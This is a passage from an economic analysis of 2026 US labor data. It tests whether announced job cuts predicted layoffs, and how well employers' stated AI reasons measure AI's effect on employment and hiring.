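JOLTS began in December 2000, and the years since include only two recessions besides the pandemic. Much of the link Chinn found could come from those two periods. If so, announcements might help predict layoffs when a recession is starting but hardly at all in an ordinary year. He also didn't test whether announcements add any information beyond weekly unemployment claims, which come out much sooner than JOLTS.

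The number of announced cuts is also small compared with the number of layoffs. Employers announced about 108,000 more cuts in the fourth quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Even if all of those had become US layoffs in the first quarter of 2026, they would have raised the total by only 2%. Layoffs would rise noticeably only if the conditions behind the announcements were also pushing thousands of other employers to cut jobs. The Cleveland Fed's finding about WARN notices makes that more plausible, though announced cuts are much less firm than those notices.

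Indeed Hiring Lab cautioned in February that public announcements don't always lead to immediate changes in the data, HR Dive reported. That is fair, but someone who expects layoffs to rise can use it to keep pushing back the date of their prediction.

### Layoffs after January

The table shows the main official figures for 2026.

| Month | JOLTS layoffs | Change in payrolls | Unemployment rate |
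|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,660,000 | +160,000 | 4.3% |
| February | 1,714,000 | −156,000 | 4.4% |
| March | 1,884,000 | +214,000 | 4.3% |
| April | 1,667,000 | +148,000 | 4.3% |
| May | 1,761,000 | +63,000 | 4.3% |
| June | 1,785,000 | +31,000 | 4.2% |
| July | 1,702,000 | −10,000 | 4.1% |
| August | 1,768,000 | +186,000 | 4.1% |
| September | 1,641,000 | +3,000 | 4.2% |
| October | 1,567,000 | +144,000 | 4.1% |
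| November | Not yet published | −6,000 | 4.0% |

The layoff figures include later revisions where available, and those for February and March are calculated here from the changes reported a month later.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated January layoffs at 1.6 million, little changed from December. It had also lowered its December estimate to 1,666,000, according to Convex Trade's *JOLTS Layoffs & Discharges Level*, a copy of the official series. The December estimate available when the January Challenger report came out was 1.8 million.

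March best fitted Chinn's forecast. Layoffs rose by 153,000 to 1.867 million in the first estimate, and the layoff rate rose from 1.1% to 1.2%, according to Khaleej Times' *US job openings drop in March; hires increase sharply* (2026). But layoffs fell by 192,000 in April. CME Group noted that the private sector accounted for the whole decline, with the largest falls in professional and business services and in retail.

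Both changes could easily be sampling error. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes* (2026), the change from March to April had to reach 237,000 to be statistically significant. Revisions can also be large. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) later raised its August estimate by 127,000, nearly as much as the March increase.

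This imprecision also makes it harder to rule out an effect from the January announcements. Even if employers had carried out all 108,435 cuts as US layoffs in one month, the increase would have been less than half the smallest increase the survey could detect. Many of the cuts would not have appeared as layoffs, because UPS relied heavily on buyouts and attrition.

Quarterly totals, which Chinn used, are less erratic. Employers laid off 5.22 million people in the fourth quarter of 2025 and 5.26 million in the first quarter of 2026, an increase of 0.8%. The total then fell to 5.21 million in the second quarter and 5.11 million in the third. Chinn was right about the direction for one quarter, but the increase was too small to mean much.

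The next rise in announcements predicted layoffs even less well. Employers announced 4% more cuts in the second quarter than in the first, and the increase would have been larger with seasonal adjustment, because the first quarter is usually the highest of the year. Layoffs nevertheless fell by 2% in the third quarter. In October there were 1,567,000 layoffs (Carter, 2026, in *Job Market*), the lowest monthly figure of the year so far.

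These two failures suggest that announcements are a poor predictor of layoffs from one quarter to the next outside recessions, but they don't refute an average relationship estimated over more than 20 years.

#### Comparing whole years

Employers laid off 17.6 million people in 2022, 19.8 million in 2023, 20.1 million in 2024 and 21.2 million in 2025, according to *Layoffs and Discharges* (2026), a page on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data site. In the first ten months of 2026, they laid off about 3% fewer people per month, on average, than in 2025.

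The Challenger total of announced cuts and layoffs both rose in 2025 and fell in 2026, which is some evidence that they are related. But layoffs changed much less than announcements did. In 2025, announcements rose 58% while layoffs rose 5%, and in 2026, announcements fell about 41% while layoffs fell 3%.

January announcements alone were a worse guide to layoffs. They rose sharply in 2023, and layoffs increased by 12% that year, though from an unusually low level in 2022. January announcements then fell in 2024 and 2025 while layoffs rose, and more than doubled in 2026 while layoffs fell.

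### Unemployment claims

Initial claims for unemployment benefits are better than JOLTS for detecting sudden changes because the government publishes them weekly. They should have risen if many employers had started to lay people off. Instead, they fell from an average of 212,250 a week in the four weeks to the end of January to 194,000 in the four weeks to 28 November.

Weekly unemployment claims never exceeded 230,000 in 2026, according to ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026). The Department of Labor must therefore have revised its first figure of 231,000 for the week of the January snowstorms. Amazon's affected US employees would mostly have begun filing in late April or May, when their time to find another job in the company ran out, but claims did not exceed 230,000 then either.

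The 181,000 claims in the last week of November may make conditions look better than they were. Thomas Simons, chief US economist at the financial firm Jefferies, called the number "good, but difficult to trust" because seasonal adjustment is unreliable around Thanksgiving. But claims had been close to 200,000 since mid-September, so the longer record doesn't depend on that week.

Brown (2026), in *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low*, charted the four-week average of jobless claims since the start of 2022. The average mostly stayed between 200,000 and 240,000 and peaked at 250,750 in June 2023, five months after the previous large January total of announced cuts. That peak slightly supports treating a high January total as a warning. The average had no similar peak in 2026, and by November it was below its usual range.

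UPS and others may have carried out their January plans even though unemployment claims are low, since people who take a buyout often can't claim benefits. But low claims are strong evidence against a broader wave of layoffs, particularly because the labor force is much larger than it was in 1969.

### Payrolls and the annual revision

The first payroll report after the Challenger release came out on 11 February. Employers added 130,000 jobs in January, more than the 75,000 economists had forecast, and unemployment fell to 4.3%, according to Fortune (2026). These figures were weak evidence about the announced cuts, because the payroll survey covers the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, and UPS, Amazon and Dow didn't announce their plans until the end of January.

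The same report cut estimated job growth for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 and lowered the estimated number of jobs in March 2025 by 898,000, according to Wichita Liberty's *January 2026 Jobs Report* (2026). Both changes came from the annual benchmark revision, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics corrects its survey estimates to match a fuller count of employment. Later revisions reduced 2025 job growth further, to an average of 9,700 a month, or roughly 116,000 for the year.

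Laura Ullrich of Indeed Hiring Lab called 2025 "an exceptionally weak year by almost any standard" in the Washington Examiner's *Payroll jobs number revised down by over a million for 2025*. She questioned how long the economy could keep growing with the job market outside health care almost at a standstill.

The revision supports people who said in January that the labor market was weak, but it doesn't show that layoffs were high or about to rise. Weak hiring is the more likely explanation for the weakness in 2025, because unemployment claims were low and the bureau had revised its December layoff estimate down.

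Employers added 214,000 jobs in March and 148,000 in April, after a February loss that had seemed to support the pessimists. Payrolls fell by 92,000 in February, when economists had expected a gain of 63,000, and the number of unemployed people rose by 203,000, according to Haver Analytics' *Employment Unexpectedly Fell in February*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since raised its estimate of the payroll loss to 156,000.

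US employers added 777,000 jobs from January through November 2026, or about 71,000 a month, based on figures in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Growth was modest but much stronger than in 2025. It was also uneven, with payrolls falling in February, July and November.

Job openings also recovered, from 6.5 million in December to 7.7 million in October. In February, the December drop had been the best official evidence for the pessimistic view. Finance and insurance gained 162,000 openings in October and professional and business services gained 108,000, according to *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026). Both industries had been among those that lost the most openings in December.

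### November's job loss and 4.0% unemployment

Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, and the government subtracted 78,000 jobs from its September and October figures, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). It revised September's gain from 60,000 to 3,000, a change almost ten times the size of November's loss, so later revisions could easily turn that loss into a gain or make it much worse.

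Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called the report "shocking", while Lindsay Rosner of Goldman Sachs Asset Management said the job market remained solid (Inquisitr, *US economy loses 6,000 jobs in November as unemployment falls to 4%*, 2026). Long was reacting to a real and sharp slowdown in job growth, but the low jobless claims that month suggest that weak hiring, rather than layoffs, caused most of it.

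Unemployment fell from 4.1% to 4.0%, but Long said it had fallen "for not great reasons", because fewer people were looking for work. The labor force shrank by 178,000 in November. People without a job count as unemployed only if they are looking for one or waiting to be called back from a layoff.

The same problem affects the comparison with January. The unemployment rate fell from 4.3% in January to 4.0% in November, but the share of adults in the labor force also fell, from 62.1% to 61.8%. The share of adults with jobs went from about 59.4% to 59.3%. If 59.3% had been working in November but the labor force share had stayed at 62.1%, unemployment would have been about 4.5%.

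An aging population explains part of the decline in participation, so 4.5% isn't a better estimate of unemployment. But the falling unemployment rate is weak evidence that workers were doing well. Someone who lost a job in the spring and stopped looking by autumn would no longer have been counted as unemployed, though any claim for benefits would still have appeared in the weekly data.

### Announced cuts from February to November

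Announced cuts fell in February to less than half of January's total and then rose for three months. They were low again from June to October and rose again in November.

| Period | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 49,795 | 108,435 | +118% |
| February | 172,017 | 48,307 | −72% |
| March | 275,240 | 60,620 | −78% |
| April | 105,441 | 83,387 | −21% |
| May | 93,816 | 97,006 | +3% |
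| June | 47,999 | 45,849 | −4% |
| July to September | 202,118 | 129,591 | −36% |
| October | 153,074 | 43,994 | −71% |
| November | 71,321 | 75,321 | +6% |
| Total | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |

January had the most announced job cuts of any month that year through November. May had the second most, 11% fewer than January. Blumenfeld reported that May's total was the highest for that month since 2020 and that technology companies accounted for 38,242 of the cuts. AI was the most common stated reason that month.

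The fall to 45,849 in June doesn't show that employers had become more confident. CME Group pointed out that layoffs usually fall in summer.

November was more unusual for the time of year, with a total 59% above the average for that month from 2015 to 2025, though slightly below November 2022. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, their most since at least 2012, and insurers announced 5,711, their most on record. Andy Challenger attributed the increase to economic conditions and to companies reorganizing around automation and AI, according to Blumenfeld.

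In December, it was still too early to know whether layoffs would follow. Some may take years; Procter & Gamble's plan, for example, runs until 2030. But what happened after January and May gave little reason to expect a general increase in layoffs.

### How much of the fall was due to DOGE

Employers announced 478,311 fewer job cuts from January through November 2026 than in the same months of 2025, mainly because DOGE had raised the 2025 total, mostly in February and March. Excluding government job cuts from both years gives a fairer comparison.

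| Announced cuts | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May, all employers | 696,309 | 397,755 | −43% |
| January to May, government | 284,827 | 15,918 | −94% |
| January to May, without government | 411,482 | 381,837 | −7% |
| January to November, all employers | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |
| January to November, government | 285,000 to 317,000 | 23,794 | −92% |
| January to November, without government | 854,000 to 886,000 | 668,716 | −22% to −25% |

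The November release includes the 2026 government total and its 92% decline from 2025, but not the 2025 figure. The range in the table is based on that rounded percentage and the 284,827 government cuts already announced by May 2025.

Government therefore accounts for 55% to 61% of the fall in the total. The firm's DOGE category gives a similar share, as DOGE was the stated reason for 293,753 cuts in all of 2025, equal to 61% of the fall. Adding the 20,976 cuts at organizations that lost federal funding raises this to 66%, but some cuts in both groups may have come in December 2025, and a few more came in 2026. DOGE probably explains a little over half of the fall and at most about two-thirds.

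The rest of the decline came mainly after May. CME Group (2026) found "a similar underlying pace" of announced cuts outside government in the first four months of both years, with 289,330 in 2026 and 320,266 in 2025. From June through November, employers outside government announced at least 35% fewer cuts than in the same months of 2025.

October alone accounts for 109,080 of the difference since May. UPS and Amazon together announced 62,000 cuts in October 2025, and no plans of that size appeared a year later. A few large announcements therefore made 2026 cuts look low relative to 2025 in October, as others had made them look high in January.

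Outside government, job cuts fell most in retail and warehousing, by 77% each. These two industries had roughly 140,000 fewer cuts, about two-thirds to three-quarters of the decline outside government. But part of the fall in warehousing comes from the change in UPS's industry label. Cuts in warehousing and transportation combined fell by about 39%.

Comparing 2026 with 2023 and 2024 avoids most of the DOGE problem. Employers announced 4% fewer cuts through November 2026 than in the same months of 2024, and 1% more than in those months of 2023. From February through November 2026, they announced 584,075 cuts, only 158 more than in the same ten months of 2023.

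## Whether stated reasons measure AI's effect on jobs

Employers cited AI for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced from January through November 2026, 160% more than in the same months of 2025, according to International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026). AI's share of all announced cuts rose from 5% to 21%.

The increase in the yearly total of job cuts attributed to AI doesn't show whether employers in January were hiding AI's role or using it as an excuse, because people who held either view would have expected an increase. Employers could have become more open about AI's role, or more of them could have started using it as an excuse. The monthly figures are more useful for choosing between these explanations.

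### AI-attributed cuts after January

| Month of 2026 | AI-attributed cuts | Share of all cuts | Technology cuts, any reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 7,624 | 7% | 22,291 |
| February | 4,680 | 10% | 11,039 |
| March | 15,341 | 25% | 18,720 |
| April | 21,490 | 26% | 33,361 |
| May | 38,579 | 40% | 38,242 |
| June | 14,029 | 31% | 15,503 |
| July | 10,970 | 33% | 9,867 |
| August | 3,462 | 7% | 6,103 |
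| September | 3,961 | 9% | 10,799 |
| October | 1,265 | 3% | 5,576 |
| November | 20,992 | 28% | 6,949 |

The figures for February and September, and the technology figure for October, come from subtracting one running total from the next. Trading Economics (2026) published the totals through September.

Block cut about 4,000 jobs in February. If Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed those cuts to AI, they would make up 85% of all the job cuts it attributed to AI that month.

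In March AI became the most common stated reason for job cuts, and it remained so for five months. Technology companies accounted for most of the increase. They announced 18,720 cuts in March, more than three times as many as any other industry, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*.

May's 38,579 AI-attributed cuts were the most in any month since the firm began tracking the reason in 2023. Financial technology companies announced 5,731 cuts that month, and Blumenfeld noted that most of these were attributed to AI. CFO Dive's coverage of the record named two companies, Coinbase and Cisco. Cisco planned to cut nearly 4,000 jobs in a restructuring meant to focus it on AI and other growing businesses. The two companies account for at most 12% of May's AI-attributed cuts, so the employers behind most of them remain unidentified.

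AI-attributed cuts then fell by almost two-thirds in June, to 14,029, but AI still accounted for more cuts than any other stated reason, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *June 2026 Challenger Report* (2026). In July, AI-attributed cuts exceeded all cuts in the technology industry by 1,103, so at least that many must have come from other industries. Many of these were probably at the payments company Visa, which announced a 7% workforce reduction as part of a drive for efficiency in which AI would reshape work, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026).

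AI fell to fourth among employers' stated reasons for job cuts in August, behind restructuring, market and economic conditions, and closings, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August 2026 Challenger Report* (2026). It was still the leading reason for the year to date, cited for 116,175 cuts, compared with 105,335 for market and economic conditions. But Human Resources Director reported that market and economic conditions led in each of the next three months and accounted for 25,107 cuts in November alone, so they have probably overtaken AI for the year.

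#### The November rebound

Andy Challenger said AI "was back in a big way" in November, and that consumer products makers and insurers were now citing it as well as technology companies, according to Inland News Today. Technology companies announced 6,949 cuts that month, so at least two-thirds of the AI-attributed cuts came from other industries, which supports his account.

Procter & Gamble's plan alone may explain much of the change. *Human Resources Director* named two companies that had cited AI among their reasons, Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts. Even if Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed every insurance and technology cut to AI, at least 8,332 AI-attributed cuts would have to come from other industries, and Procter & Gamble's plan is the most likely source.

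Blumenfeld put Ohio's job cuts for November at 15,790. That total is a rough upper limit on how many of the counted cuts came from Procter & Gamble's plan, assuming the firm that compiles the count recorded the plan at the company's Ohio headquarters. If Procter & Gamble had emphasized cost savings instead of AI, AI's share of November's cuts might have been between 7% and 17% instead of 28%.

Three months earlier, the firm probably recorded Procter & Gamble's cuts under a different reason. It named the company as one of two behind the 10,057 consumer products cuts in August, when Ohio had 8,743 cuts. Employers nationwide cited AI for only 3,462 cuts that month, so restructuring, with 16,173, is a more likely category. The two announcements may have had different causes, but UPS and Amazon also seem to have changed categories between announcements.

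### What the swings imply

Job cuts that employers attributed to AI fell by 97% between May and October, then rose almost 17-fold in a month. AI tools were improving quickly over the summer, so something other than their ability to do people's work must have caused most of these changes.

This is partly because technology companies were cutting fewer jobs overall. Their cuts fell from 38,242 in May to 5,576 in October, and many companies that wanted to reorganize around AI had presumably just done so. Layoff announcements are also irregular. A company that eliminates 4,000 jobs in May is unlikely to announce another 4,000 in June, even if AI keeps taking over its work at the same pace.

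But technology companies also seem to have cited AI for a smaller share of their job cuts. From March to July, AI-attributed cuts across all industries equaled 87% of technology cuts. From August to October, they equaled 39%, so even if technology companies made every AI-attributed cut, they gave other reasons for at least 61% of their cuts.

Companies that cut jobs in the fall may have had different reasons from those that cut in the spring. Companies may also have become more careful about what they said. In the report for July, released on 6 August, Andy Challenger said that naming AI could please investors "while pushing current and prospective employees away", and that companies had gone from hedging about AI to "aggressively citing it". In August, cuts attributed to AI fell by 68%.

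#### Two unknown shares

The problem can be written as a short formula. Let $N$ be the number of cuts for which employers cite AI, and let $p$ be the share of those cuts that AI really caused. Let $r$ be the share of all AI-caused cuts for which employers cite AI. The cuts that AI caused and employers attributed to it equal both $N \times p$ and $T \times r$, where $T$ is the true number of AI-caused cuts. So

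$T = N \times \dfrac{p}{r}$

People who think employers use AI as an excuse believe $p$ is low, while those who think employers hide AI's role believe $r$ is low. Both can be right, and the estimate of cuts caused by AI varies widely with $p$ and $r$. If AI caused only 10% of the cuts attributed to it in 2026, and employers admitted its role in half the cuts it caused, then it caused about 28,000 cuts through November. If AI caused 90% of the cuts attributed to it, and employers admitted its role in only a quarter of the cuts it caused, the total was about 513,000. These shares are illustrative, but nobody has measured $p$ or $r$ well enough to rule out most of this range.

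The monthly changes are informative only if the ratio of $p$ to $r$ stays about the same. If employers become half as willing to mention AI, the count falls by half even though AI's effect hasn't changed. Challenger's account of how companies changed their messaging is good evidence that the ratio changes.

How well stated reasons measure AI's effect probably also differs between industries. By July 2026, Challenger, Gray & Christmas had attributed only 39 health care cuts to AI in the entire series, all at a California telehealth provider in October 2025. Hospitals may have replaced very few people with AI, but a hospital with a unionized staff also has more reason to avoid mentioning it than a software company that sells AI. The dispute over the 12 nursing jobs at Montefiore shows how such a cut can stay out of the AI category. Challenger uses a separate category, "Technological Update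 (possibly AI)," when an employer says new technology was the main reason for layoffs and only alludes to AI.

Duke University's survey of finance chiefs implies 502,000 AI-related cuts, more than three times as many as employers had attributed to AI by the end of November. The difference could include unannounced cuts, cuts that companies announced but attributed to other causes, and planned cuts they didn't carry out. The survey can't distinguish these, because it asked executives what they expected and didn't follow individual jobs.

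### Comparing exposed workers with others

Economists can avoid relying on employers' explanations by comparing people whose work AI can do, or already does, with people whose work it can't. If AI is reducing employment, the first group should do worse than the second after AI tools spread.

Elena Magrini told Human Resources Director in October that labor data showed no mass replacement of workers. Her statement is some evidence, because her company, Lightcast, follows the job market closely. But she gave no figures, and a few occupations could have had substantial losses without mass replacement.

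#### Lower pay but no fewer jobs

Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, tried to measure the effect directly in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They used the Anthropic Economic Index, which is based on what people use the AI model Claude for, whereas earlier research mostly relied on experts or models to estimate which tasks AI could do in theory. They matched the index to 321 occupations and classed those scoring at least 0.5 as highly exposed.

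They then made a difference-in-differences comparison, which measures how much an outcome changed in the exposed occupations and subtracts the change in the others:

$\text{effect} = (\text{exposed after} - \text{exposed before}) - (\text{others after} - \text{others before})$

The subtraction removes anything that affected all occupations equally, such as a general slowdown in hiring. The data ran from 2015 to 2025, and the period after 2023 counted as "after".

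AI had no detectable effect on employment in the exposed occupations, but real wage growth was 6.7% lower. Edlich and Slok concluded that companies were using AI to hold down pay instead of shrinking their workforces. They estimated the lost pay at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

If they are right, a count of job cuts misses the main harm AI does to workers. But their breakdown by income is hard to accept. They put the decline at 24.3% for service workers and 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, and found no significant effect for top earners. Low-paid workers received unusually large raises when employers were short of staff after the pandemic, and those raises later slowed. The comparison removes changes common to all occupations, but not a change that mainly affected low-paid ones. Some of the apparent effect of AI could therefore be this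 slowdown in raises.

The employment result is more believable, but Claude's users aren't typical of all AI users, so some occupations may be in the wrong group. The data also stop in 2025, before AI became the leading stated reason for job cuts in the spring and before much of the improvement in AI agents.

#### Young workers

An occupation's total employment can also hide changes among new entrants. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used ADP payroll records to compare workers by age. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older people in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

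They found that employment adjusted while pay changed little, the opposite of Edlich and Slok's result. The two results are easier to reconcile on employment than on wages. If people aged 22 to 25 make up a tenth of an occupation, a 13% decline among them lowers its total employment by only 1.3%, which a study of whole occupations could easily miss.

Critics of the Stanford result point to pandemic over-hiring and higher interest rates. A company that stops hiring employs fewer young people within a year or two because its existing juniors get older. The researchers tried to account for this by comparing workers more and less exposed to AI within the same company, so a company-wide hiring freeze shouldn't produce the result, though a freeze aimed mainly at software teams still could.

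In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), the Budget Lab at Yale compared how quickly the mix of occupations had changed since the release of ChatGPT with the pace of change in earlier periods, including the spread of the internet. It found no discernible disruption across the labor market as a whole. This is consistent with the Stanford finding, because young people in a few occupations are too small a group to change the national mix very much.

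In December 2025, Goldman Sachs analysts found no relationship between AI exposure and labor market outcomes across the economy, but companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut their job openings more sharply that year (Fortune, 2025). Those companies may have been cutting back for other reasons too, since many were presumably technology companies.

The analysts also found that companies attributed to AI just over 15% of the layoffs they discussed in third-quarter earnings calls. Most such calls take place in October and November, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed to AI 17% of the cuts announced in those two months. The two counts of how often companies cited AI are therefore fairly close, but neither can show whether AI was the real reason for the cuts.

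The negative findings in the 2025 studies need updating because AI could do much less office work then than it could by late 2026. The studies are better evidence about where an effect would first appear, and the Stanford and Goldman results both suggest that would be in hiring.

### Jobs that employers never filled

A company can use AI to shrink without laying anyone off. Suppose 2% of its office workers leave each month, and AI allows it to replace only half of them. After a year it will have about 11% fewer office workers. It will have had no reason to announce anything, file a WARN notice or pay severance, and nobody will have claimed unemployment benefits because of the policy. The people most affected are the applicants who would have been hired, and they have no way of knowing it.

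Employers also have practical reasons to hire fewer people rather than lay workers off. Hiring less costs less, does less damage to morale, and is easier to reverse if the AI tools work less well than expected. In Davenport and Srinivasan's survey, 29% of executives said they were already hiring fewer people.

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the nonprofit RAISE US found that white-collar employment was 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). It had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The two groups concluded that the gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause.

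If white-collar employment was on its trend in April 2023, about 800,000 of the missing jobs are growth that never happened. The other 700,000 are an actual decline, which companies can also achieve through attrition. The whole gap averages about 35,000 jobs a month over the 43 months to November 2026. US employers hire more than five million people a month, so hiring less than 1% fewer would be enough to produce the gap, and the official totals could look normal throughout.

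#### Other causes of the gap

The 1.5 million figure measures a departure from a trend, and AI is only one possible cause. The trend is based on years of low interest rates and rapid growth at technology companies. White-collar employment began to fall in spring 2023, as the Federal Reserve was finishing the fastest part of its rate increases and many companies were correcting for overhiring during the pandemic. ChatGPT was only a few months old, and few companies could have reorganized their office work around it by then. AI more plausibly explains why the gap kept widening in 2025 and 2026 than why it first appeared.

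The DOGE cuts of 2025 may also have contributed to the gap, since they presumably eliminated many office jobs. If the white-collar figures include federal employees, these cuts could explain up to a fifth of it.

The growth in other jobs rules out a general slump as the cause. Whatever held back hiring affected office work much more than the rest of the economy. AI would have that effect, but so would higher interest rates, which hit technology and finance hard, and moving office jobs abroad.

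RAISE US also has a stake in the subject, because the nonprofit has more reason to exist if AI is displacing many people. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former governor of Indiana, founded it to help workers adapt to AI, with more than $500 million to spend. Its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, Amazon and UPS. These interests are a reason to be careful with the suggestion that AI caused the gap, though they don't make the employment figures wrong.

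#### Goldman Sachs's count of layoffs

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed 193,226 announced cuts to AI over the same period. The totals are within 8% of each other, which is unsurprising because both depend on what companies said.

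Goldman's figure for layoffs that companies attributed to AI is about one-seventh of the gap that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found. Even if AI caused all of those layoffs and each one permanently removed an American office job, they would leave more than 1.2 million of the missing jobs unexplained. If AI explains even a fifth of those jobs, it has reduced employment more by preventing hires than through the layoffs attributed to it.

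AI-attributed cuts are also very small compared with ordinary turnover. In the first ten months of 2026, employers announced 121,401 of them, equal to 0.7% of the roughly 17.1 million layoffs in that period. Low unemployment claims are therefore good evidence that AI hadn't caused mass layoffs by November, but they can't show whether AI really caused the cuts attributed to it or how many people it had kept from being hired.

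### Attempts to collect better data

Official surveys don't fill this gap. JOLTS doesn't collect employers' reasons for layoffs, and it can't count hires that employers decided against. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026) examines what existing federal data could show as more workplaces adopt AI.

In March 2025 New York's labor department began asking employers on its WARN form whether automation or other new technology was a reason for their layoffs. An answer on a government form should be more reliable than a press release, because the employer gains no publicity from it and may have to defend it. But the form covers only layoffs large enough to require a notice, so it misses a company that shrinks by replacing only half of the people who leave.

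US senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a broader approach in November 2025. Their AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require large companies and federal agencies to report regularly to the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off, how many they had hired, and how many positions they had left empty because of AI. The number of positions left empty would be the most valuable figure, since no existing count includes it, but also the hardest to report accurately. A manager who leaves a post vacant while sales are slow and the remaining staff are using AI may not know which of the two made that possible.

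Some companies couldn't say how many jobs AI eliminated even if they wanted to, because they never defined which work their AI tools were supposed to change. Magrini thinks workplace AI projects often fail because companies start by asking what they can automate, without a specific business problem in mind.

Disclosure rules could also make the existing count less accurate. In August, Andy Challenger predicted that companies would be "even more careful in their announcements" as regulations took shape, which would make AI's effect on jobs harder to track. If he is right, companies could attribute fewer cuts to AI after a reporting law passes even if AI is replacing more people than before, and legislators might conclude that the problem was shrinking.

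Employers know what they did much better than why they did it, so records of their actions would be more useful than their stated reasons. If researchers could link what a company uses AI for to its payroll and hiring records, they could compare teams that adopted a tool early with similar teams that adopted it later, and see whether the early adopters shrank or stopped hiring junior staff.
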